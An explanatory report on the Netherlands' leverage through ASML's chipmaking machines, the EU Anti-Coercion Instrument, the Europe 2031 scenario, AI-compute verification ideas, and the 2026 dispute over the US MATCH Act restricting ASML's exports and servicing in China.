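The United States could respond by stopping deliveries of Cymer's light sources and of the part that holds and moves the mask, which ASML makes in Connecticut. This would do limited additional harm to ASML, because nearly all its EUV customers are in the countries that the Dutch would be cutting off, leaving it few buyers for finished machines. The harm would be greater if the ban covered Cymer's light sources for DUV machines, which ASML could otherwise keep selling to China. Stopping deliveries would also prolong the shortage of EUV machines, which Washington would want to end.

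Other US responses would do more damage. Washington could end the Dutch exemption from the US foreign direct product rule and then decide which of ASML's exports to allow. It could also order American companies to stop providing cloud services or AI models to Dutch or European customers. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly this can work.

The United States could also impose financial sanctions. In 2025 it sanctioned several judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou, said that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Sanctions on ASML or Dutch officials could cause similar trouble on a much larger scale, because banks worldwide avoid dealing with people and companies on American sanctions lists.

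The Dutch air force flies F-35 fighters, which need American parts and software. Poland and the Baltic states depend even more on the United States, to deter Russia. If the United States threatened to reduce that protection, these allies would put pressure on the Netherlands.

Each of these replies would also do some harm to the United States. American cloud companies earn a lot of money in Europe, and customers elsewhere would trust them less after a cut-off. But Europe would be hurt sooner, which favours Washington. A cloud service can stop within hours, whereas withholding EUV machines would hardly reduce the supply of chips during the first year. The Dutch would have to hold out for that year to get the full benefit of their threat, and this is the hardest of the three conditions for leverage to meet.

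The threat might still be believable if Europe had already lost most of what Washington could take away, for example through a long ban on all American AI and cloud services. In an ordinary trade dispute, American officials would have good reason to doubt that the Dutch would carry it out.

Europe could also use ASML's position to bargain without making threats. Europe 2031 suggests using it to obtain more American chips for European data centres. Chipmakers already want to secure machines for 2030, so they would value a promise of reliable deliveries. ASML would have to agree to any such deal, because it decides whose machine to build first, and the Dutch government can only grant or refuse export licences.

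### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, which EU officials considered using over China's rare-earth controls, has been in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to force a decision on the EU or one of its members. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months.
2. The member states decide whether the measures amount to coercion. This requires a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.
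3. The EU tries to negotiate a solution.
4. If that fails, the Commission proposes countermeasures, and national representatives vote on them in a committee.

The countermeasures can include tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, limits on investment and intellectual property rights, and restrictions on exports, which could in principle cover ASML's machines. Unlike EU sanctions, they don't require unanimity, so no single government can veto them.

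The law applies only to attempts to influence a European decision, which leaves a gap that matters for AI. China's pressure on the Netherlands over Nexperia might qualify. The American order of June 2026 probably would not, because Washington wanted to keep certain models away from all foreigners and was not asking Europe for anything. The law was also too slow, since the investigation alone could have taken months and the order lasted 18 days.

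The Europe 2031 scenario places the first use of the instrument in 2029. In it, the United States limits how much its AI companies can sell to about 100 countries, including most of Europe, and Europe's supply roughly halves. The Commission decides after four months that this is coercion. It rules out tariffs on American cloud services because they would make scarce AI even more expensive for Europeans. The most painful option would be to restrict ASML's exports to American fabs in Arizona and its servicing of machines there, but the vote on this fails. The Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the three Baltic states vote against, and Italy abstains.

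Under the real rules, those seven countries could not block a qualified majority. They have about 28 per cent of the EU's population, which leaves 20 states with 72 per cent. The vote would fail only if another large country, such as Germany or Spain, also refused to support it. Fear of Washington may well divide Europe, as it does in the story, but the instrument is harder to block than the story suggests.

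### How Washington takes over ASML in Europe 2031

Europe 2031, a scenario eight authors published in June 2026, follows two fictional Europeans: Caroline, who works on AI policy at the European Commission, and Christian, who founds a company in San Francisco. In the scenario, Washington forces the Dutch in 2028 to stop exporting ASML's older DUV machines to China. Other EU countries offer little support, and the Dutch get nothing in return (*Summary*, 2026).

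By 2031 Europe has fallen far behind in AI, several governments are deep in debt, and Chinese loans are drawing southern Europe away from the United States. The White House fears that China will gain access to ASML's technology, so it proposes moving the company into a Dutch-American holding company in which Washington would have the deciding vote on production, customers and technology transfer. In return it offers investment and a share of American AI profits, at first perhaps 100 euros a year for every European.

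In the scenario described in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026), the Dutch, German and French leaders decline. Washington then threatens to cut the whole EU off from American AI, and China threatens to review its rare earth exports if the Dutch sign. The Americans can wait, because they and their Taiwanese partners have built up enough EUV machines and repair skills to last longer without ASML than Europe can last without frontier AI. The EU eventually gives in.

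Two days after the scenario's release, the United States issued an order against Anthropic's models. The scenario includes no event of this kind until 2029. But Washington lifted the order in less than three weeks, which fits the scenario less well.

Some critics think the ending follows from the assumption of a race. In a race, they argue, only rank matters, so Europe's large market, skilled workers and industry count only if they help it move up. ASML then looks like something for one of the leaders to seize, when it could be Europe's best source of leverage. Without that assumption, Europe might do well as a rich customer that gets along better with the United States and China than they do with each other.

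This objection is partly right. China and the United States do not clearly want the same thing from AI, and it is doubtful that being first brings a lasting advantage. If Washington did not believe that a few months could decide everything, it would have less reason to risk breaking with its allies over ASML. But a government might want control of ASML without believing in a race to superintelligence. American officials have tried for years to keep ASML's machines out of China, partly for military reasons.

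Europe's market has little value in the story partly because compute is scarce. American AI companies have more customers than they can serve, so they can sell at home whatever Europe no longer buys. The same shortage makes ASML's machines more valuable. If compute were plentiful, a halt in deliveries of the machines would matter less, but losing European customers would hurt American companies more, so Europe would still have some leverage.

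In a long Substack critique of the scenario, Frederike lists other assumptions that all have to hold. The best models must keep a lasting lead, companies must adopt AI within a few years, and using the very best model must be worth its price. In the scenario, Washington and Beijing also both ban open-weight models, which removes Europe's most obvious substitute. Beijing would give up one of its best ways of spreading Chinese technology, and nobody could recall the models people had already downloaded.

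Frederike mainly objects that the authors describe the harm of ignoring their warning but not the harm of following it if they are wrong. Europe might spend enormous sums and become more dependent on American cloud companies. Daan Juijn, one of the authors, replied to similar criticism that in a crisis Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres on its soil (Schaefer). Their owners would lose the use of very expensive equipment. But if those data centres mainly served Europeans, Europe would be switching off its own AI. The threat would work better if the data centres also ran a lot of work for customers in the United States.

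### Coalitions and Pax Silica

Europe 2031 proposes that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a coalition with middle powers such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Together these countries could demand access to frontier AI, or safer and more reliable models.

Such a coalition could disrupt chip supply faster than the Netherlands could. A halt in EUV deliveries takes about a year to reduce the supply of chips, but new AI processors are useless without memory, much of which comes from South Korea, and chipmakers cannot store Japanese photoresist for long. If Japan joined, buyers cut off from ASML's immersion DUV machines could not buy from Nikon instead.

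The members might never use this power. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence, and South Korean memory makers earn large profits from American AI companies. Frederike also points out that the members would compete for the same scarce chips and investment. A member might leave the others if Washington offered it a better deal. Frederike thinks that American guarantees of access would hold only as long as Washington lost nothing by honouring them, and cites the scenario's own rationing of AI in 2029 as an example.

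A coalition could have more modest aims than forcing concessions, and some agreements would be useful even if no member ever withheld anything. Members could agree to compensate one another for retaliation, not to replace a member's exports during a dispute, or to ask together for advance notice of new American restrictions.

In June 2026, the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain. The group resembles the future that participants in the Institut Montaigne workshop liked best, an alliance that reduces dependence on China and in which Europe supplies what it is good at. Membership may also help EU countries speak jointly to Washington, which, Bruegel notes, prefers to deal with them one at a time.

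Pax Silica gives its members little protection from the United States, which leads it. Britain was a member from the beginning but failed to get an exemption from the American order against Anthropic's models. The workshop participants saw this problem and wanted Europe, even within an alliance, to keep some chokepoints that the United States depends on.

### Europe as mediator

Europe 2031 says that mediating between the United States and China might become the coalition's most important role. The two governments have set up regular talks on AI without European help, so they do not need help starting talks. They might need help if they ever agreed to limit AI, because each would want to check that the other was keeping its promises.

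Nuclear arms control offers a good precedent. In 1976, on a Swedish initiative, an international group of scientists began to work out how a worldwide network of seismic stations could detect secret nuclear tests. Sweden and Norway played leading parts in this work, and the group's methods became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. The treaty has not entered into force, but the stations operate and have detected all of North Korea's declared tests. Norway was a NATO member throughout, which shows that a country can contribute to verification without being neutral.

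For AI, inspectors would want to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they are doing. European companies and laboratories could develop seals for servers, tests of where a chip is, or ways to confirm the size of a training run without revealing the model. ASML could help with the first question. The company says it can account for every EUV machine through remote monitoring, according to Casteels. If it also recorded every pass of a wafer, Patel's figures would give an upper limit on new compute:

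new AI compute per year = EUV passes recorded / 2 million per gigawatt

With 200 million passes in a year, for example, the world's chipmakers could have produced at most about 100 gigawatts' worth of chips like Nvidia's Rubin. A secret factory with one EUV machine could make less than 0.3 gigawatts' worth a year.

This check would work much better for the United States and its allies than for China, which makes its AI chips with DUV machines and is developing its own EUV machines. ASML learns something about the DUV machines in China by servicing them, but a ban on servicing would end that. Chipmakers would also object to sharing production figures they regard as trade secrets.

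Trust is another obstacle, because Chinese officials have seen the Netherlands restrict ASML's exports under American pressure and the EU join Pax Silica. They would hardly accept a Dutch company's count of the world's chips unless their own experts could check the data. The seismic network addressed similar Soviet doubts about Western measurements by placing stations in many countries and giving every government the same data.

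## The dispute over the MATCH Act, April to December 2026

In April 2026, members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in Congress. One of its main aims is to ban the servicing of ASML's machines in China. The act would give the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to match American export controls on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' products.

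### What the bill covers

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House version of the MATCH Act on 2 April. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would restrict some chipmaking equipment everywhere in China, and nearly all such equipment in certain factories.

The countrywide restrictions are for machines that China cannot yet make in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. American officials would draw up the list, but it would have to include every immersion DUV machine, "regardless of overlay", whereas in 2023 tenths of a nanometre in overlay decided which machines needed a Dutch licence. The list would also include some etching and deposition tools. Officials would have to refuse every licence to export these items to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to service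 them there.

The stricter rules cover factories that make advanced chips in China, and any factory that belongs or ever belonged to Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese maker of chip equipment. They would ban shipments to these factories of anything that Washington could bring under its export controls. As in the American rules of December 2024, that includes any product containing a chip from a factory that uses American tools.

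The House bill also covers factories of companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with one of these firms, and it does not require these factories to be in China. Read literally, it could stop ASML from supplying the French and Italian factories of STMicroelectronics, which has Hua Hong make some of its microcontrollers, though Congress is very unlikely to have intended this.

The act would exempt foreign-owned factories in China if they exist when it becomes law and remain foreign-owned. The table shows how the House bill would treat three kinds of factory.

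| Factory in China | Immersion DUV machines | Other chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC, Shanghai | No sales or servicing | No sales or servicing |
| Chinese maker of car chips with no link to the named companies | No sales or servicing | Depends on the official list |
| SK Hynix's existing memory plant, Wuxi | Exempt | Exempt |

### One machine in Shanghai

Suppose SMIC bought an NXT:1980i in 2024 and uses it in Shanghai, where ASML's engineers maintain it. If the April House bill became law on 1 January 2027, the procedure would be as follows.

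| Date | What happens | Can ASML service the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Washington starts talks with the Dutch | Yes, if the Dutch government allows it |
| 2 March (day 60) | Officials list the equipment and factories | Yes |
| 1 April (day 90) | Officials tell Congress which allies have not acted | Yes |
| 31 May (day 150) | If the Dutch have adopted the controls, Dutch law bans the servicing | No |
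| 31 May (day 150) | If they have not, Washington must write a rule that bans it | No, once the rule is out |
| 1 January 2032 | The act expires | Depends on the rules then in force |

The machine loses ASML's support whichever way the Dutch decide, and their decision determines only whether Dutch or US law forbids that support. The ban would also cover remote work, such as software updates, and even advice on maintenance.

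Washington could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, to 29 August at the latest. The secretaries of defence and energy would have to agree, and the ally would already have to be taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict. A Dutch government that refused outright therefore could not use the extension to gain time.

If the Netherlands adopted the controls later, the United States could withdraw its own. If the Dutch then relaxed them, American officials would have to reimpose the US controls within 60 days of determining that this had happened. The Dutch would handle licensing again, but would have little discretion over China.

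The bill sets no separate date for the rule that bans the servicing, so ASML might be able to continue it for some time after day 150. The controls in the House version would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes them as almost immutable once they are law. By 2032 China may need ASML's immersion machines much less, if the bank UBS is right that Chinese versions will reach high-volume production between 2028 and 2031.

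### How the bill changed

Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a second version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. It has the same deadlines as the first but recommends "positive incentives" for allies. It also sets two conditions for taking a Chinese machine off the list. Chinese production would have to meet 75 per cent of demand in China and the other restricted countries, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would have to be at least as willing to buy the Chinese machine as the market leader's.

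The House and Senate bills differ in at least one way that could matter to the Dutch, although ChinaTalk considers them identical in substance. Under the House bill, American controls take effect unless officials certify that allies have complied. Under the Senate bill, officials must first state that diplomacy with the country concerned has failed and that more delay would materially undermine American security. An administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation could withhold this statement, but it would then miss a legal deadline.

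Baumgartner soon offered a softer text himself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dated 20 April.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Exports to the listed factories | Always refused | Always refused | Normally refused |
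| Servicing in those factories | Always refused | Always refused | Needs a licence |
| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years |

"Normally refused" means a presumption of denial, where officials refuse by default unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The substitute would also have American officials write to the heads of foreign equipment makers explaining the penalties for breaking the rules.

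The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act, and its supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill. The House passed an earlier version of that bill by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, because most Democrats objected to the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before (Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

In early December Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose text came out on 8 December, included it. The bill also deals with submarines, waterways and forests, so few members are likely to vote against all of it over ASML.

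Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that Congress had softened the MATCH Act since the original version. He said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. Their report does not specify which provisions changed. In the April substitute, Baumgartner had been willing to give up mainly time and the automatic refusal of licences. According to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026), a Dutch report of 9 December, the bill would still affect both ASML's less modern machines and its servicing in China if diplomacy failed.

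As of 9 December, the final vote had not taken place, and the House was expected to hold its own vote within days. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, put the chance of the act passing at more than 90 per cent, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma* (2026). ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, Sebastian Reyn, told Dutch MPs the same day that passing the act would not guarantee its implementation. The administration would first have to decide how to apply it, and the act calls for talks with partners.

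The Trump administration's record gives Reyn some support, though he had an interest in calming people. The administration has made no substantive update to the controls on chipmaking equipment since taking office, and it has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. ChinaTalk expects it to enforce little beyond the minimum.

### Would Chinese factories stall?

The servicing ban could have a larger effect than the sales ban, because it would apply to the machines China already has. An immersion machine gets its light from an excimer laser, which sends electric pulses through a gas mixture that contains fluorine. The fluorine gradually damages the electrodes, so engineers have to refresh the gas and eventually replace the chamber. They also have to recalibrate the machine, because small shifts in its moving parts and lenses worsen overlay (the alignment between patterns), which must be very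 accurate for multi-patterning.

Some experts think that without support from ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, all the two companies' advanced tools in China would break down within a year and stay inoperable, ChinaTalk reports.

ChinaTalk doubts that this would happen. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines in China are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally, and subcontractors employ others. If the foreign companies left, Chinese fabs could hire the same people at higher pay. But some specialised jobs need engineers from the Netherlands or other countries.

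Parts would be harder to replace than people. The lasers come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan, and ChinaTalk finds it unclear whether these suppliers could keep delivering directly to Chinese fabs. The April House bill seems clearer, at least for SMIC, because it bars almost every item, including parts, from SMIC's factories, but whether it would be enforced is uncertain. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply lasers, and unauthorised vendors already make spare parts from leaked designs.

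The two predictions differ mainly in how good the substitutes are. A machine stops if even one essential part is missing, so:

share of machines still running = (chance of replacing one part)^(number of parts that wear out)

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that five essential parts wear out in each machine every year.

| Chance of replacing each part | Still running after 1 year | After 2 years |
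|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% |

If Chinese fabs could find only half the parts, nearly all the machines would stop within a year. If they could find 98 per cent of the parts, the ban would be a nuisance. Real fabs could do better than the table suggests, because they can take parts from stopped machines, or worse, because a copied part may fit but make the machine less precise.

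Fabs would have at least five months to stockpile parts before the ban, or eight under the April substitute. All three April texts require officials who grant an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

A complete standstill within a year therefore looks unlikely, though nobody has tested this. A gradual loss of output and precision is more plausible, and it would hurt production of large AI chips most. A fab could move a less precise machine to simpler chips and keep its best parts for the advanced lines.

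ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in making this argument because it would lose sales under the act. The argument is more convincing for etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are already at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, than for lithography.

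### Fairness and security

Supporters of the act think it unfair that ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service equipment in China's advanced fabs when American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not. According to ChinaTalk, this work can bring in as much as a quarter of an allied company's income.

That is a good argument for equal rules, but it does not show how strict they should be. Washington could also treat everyone equally by letting American companies back into Chinese fabs. The case for the strict version depends on security. Congress wrote in both April bills that AI is "transforming military affairs and the balance of power", and Baumgartner wants to keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China.

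The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, disputes that ASML's exports would give China a technological advantage, according to a headline in The Hague Insider, a Dutch news site. That claim is hard to defend for immersion machines in general, since SMIC uses them to make its 7-nanometre chips. It would be easier to defend if Heinen meant that China still cannot catch up using the machines the Dutch allow.

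Another reason to put controls into law is that a president could not bargain them away. ChinaTalk thinks this might help American negotiators, who could tell Beijing that they had no power to lift the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has thanked Congress for strengthening his position in this way with a different law. ChinaTalk's main precedent is the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms and, in ChinaTalk's view, caused little backlash. But Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 because of the amendment, and Jewish emigration, which Congress had wanted to increase, fell. Beijing might likewise retaliate regardless of which branch of the American government had acted.

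### What ASML could lose

ASML had sales of 32.7 billion euros in 2025 and expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China. Estimates of how much the act would cost the company vary widely.

| Estimate | Sales at risk | Compared with 2025 sales |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, November 2026 | 10% of projected revenue | about €3.3 billion at the 2025 level |
| Morningstar, spring 2026 | €5–7 billion | 15–21% |
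| IO+, October 2026 | up to $9 billion (about €7.8 billion) | up to 24% |

The Morningstar figure comes from ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The JPMorgan figure comes from Pascoe's *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%* (2026). The highest figure comes from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

A fifth of ASML's 2025 sales is about 6.5 billion euros. Morningstar and IO+ therefore seem to count almost all of its Chinese business, while JPMorgan seems to count about half. JPMorgan's lower figure may be closer to the actual loss, because foreign-owned fabs in China could remain customers. Morningstar added that demand is so strong that ASML could sell most of the machines elsewhere.

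ASML cannot redirect its servicing in the same way, because a machine in Shanghai has to be repaired there. In JPMorgan's worst case, the company would lose up to half its revenue from servicing immersion machines. The bank also expects earnings per share to fall by about 12 per cent.

Chinese customers may already be buying ahead of the act, as they probably did before the Dutch rules of 2023. China provided about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. If sales in the two halves were equal, it would need to provide about 24 per cent in the second half to reach 20 per cent for the year. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, instead said demand was strong because China keeps building new fabs.

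By 9 December, ASML was publicly opposing the act and warning of knock-on effects across the chip industry, according to *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act* (Boero, 2026).

### The Dutch campaign against the act

The Dutch government has objected mainly on grounds of sovereignty. According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's analysis, Sjoerdsma's letters to parliament opposed the act's reach beyond American territory and said that countries should be responsible for their own export controls. He held talks in Washington in June, the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described him as mainly irritated afterwards.

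Dutch objections sharpened as the vote approached. On 18 November, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the government had formally rejected the act. The government called the act's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary. Sjoerdsma then cut short a trip to the Gulf to spend two days lobbying the American government and members of Congress (Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

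The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) suggests that the campaign may have come too late. Dutch ministers had been raising the matter in Washington since at least June, so any delay was probably in applying public pressure.

Other European governments have supported Jetten, who made his criticism just before a technology summit that the Netherlands hosted with France. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls. Jetten promised to "do whatever it takes", but he meant persuading the Americans and finding a common solution.

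The EU would have a better case for using its Anti-Coercion Instrument against the MATCH Act than it had over Anthropic's models in June, because the act threatens a trade measure in order to change a Dutch decision. But if the Commission took the usual four months to investigate, only about 30 of the 150 days would be left for member states to vote and the EU to negotiate.

China has used the dispute to criticise Washington. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes Jetten, Šefčovič and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, who had said he opposed such laws during a visit to Beijing on 25 November. Chinese officials have reason to encourage the Dutch, because if The Hague refused to adopt the controls, Beijing could blame the ban on Washington alone.

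This gives the Dutch government an awkward choice. If it adopted the controls itself, it would keep formal authority over ASML's exports, but China might retaliate as it did with the ban on Nexperia's chips. If it let Washington impose them, it could tell Beijing that the decision was American, as in 2023 and 2024, but it would be accepting American authority over the Netherlands' largest company.

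### The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982

European governments have successfully resisted an American export control of this kind before. In the early 1980s, Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from taking part. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence.

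European governments told their companies to fulfil their contracts anyway, and France formally ordered one American-owned manufacturer to deliver. In September, a court in The Hague ruled that Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had to deliver measuring equipment for the pipeline despite the ban. The US government punished some of the companies that obeyed their own governments, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

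ChinaTalk expects the allies to resist the MATCH Act less than they resisted Reagan over the pipeline. Reagan acted with little consultation, whereas Washington has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years. Both countries also implicitly accept that the United States can use the foreign direct product rule to stop smuggling through other places. European leaders thought the pipeline mattered to their energy security, while the MATCH Act mainly threatens the profits of particular companies. ChinaTalk adds that the allies have put up with worse in recent years, including American threats to annex Greenland.

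Resistance is also harder for ASML than it was for the pipeline companies, because ASML constantly needs new American parts. The French company Alsthom could make the turbines' most important American part, the rotor, under a licence from General Electric. Reagan could also end the pipeline sanctions by himself, but if the MATCH Act became law, the president could only enforce it loosely, not repeal it.

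A Dutch government or court could still order ASML to honour its service contracts in China, as the court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver in 1982. According to ChinaTalk, Washington could punish ASML for breaking the rules by cutting it off from American technology, fining it or seizing its assets. A complete cut-off seems unlikely, because it would also stop the EUV deliveries on which the American AI industry depends. Fines would not stop those deliveries, and ASML could not easily avoid paying them while it has large sites in the United States.

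### Has Dutch pressure changed anything?

Congress seems to value Dutch consent. All three April texts put diplomacy first, and the Senate calls an agreement with allies the "most sustainable path". Controls work better if the Dutch government enforces them, because it has the export records and authority over ASML's head office.

Even so, it is doubtful that the Dutch got the bill softened. Baumgartner's substitute came only 18 days after his original, well before Sjoerdsma's talks in June. The substitute could reflect private Dutch diplomacy, American companies' complaints or ordinary bargaining in the committee. Congress may have made further changes in response to European objections before December, but neither McGuire nor Gallego gave that as a reason.

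There is no public sign that any American lawmaker changed position for fear of losing ASML's machines. This suggests that supplying an indispensable machine is not enough by itself to make Congress back down. The dispute is weak evidence about what a threat could achieve, because the Dutch, as in the earlier talks, have not publicly threatened to withhold anything.

If the administration later enforced the act loosely, that would not show much Dutch influence either, because Trump has his own reasons to be lenient with China, including the truce over rare earths and the talks on AI.
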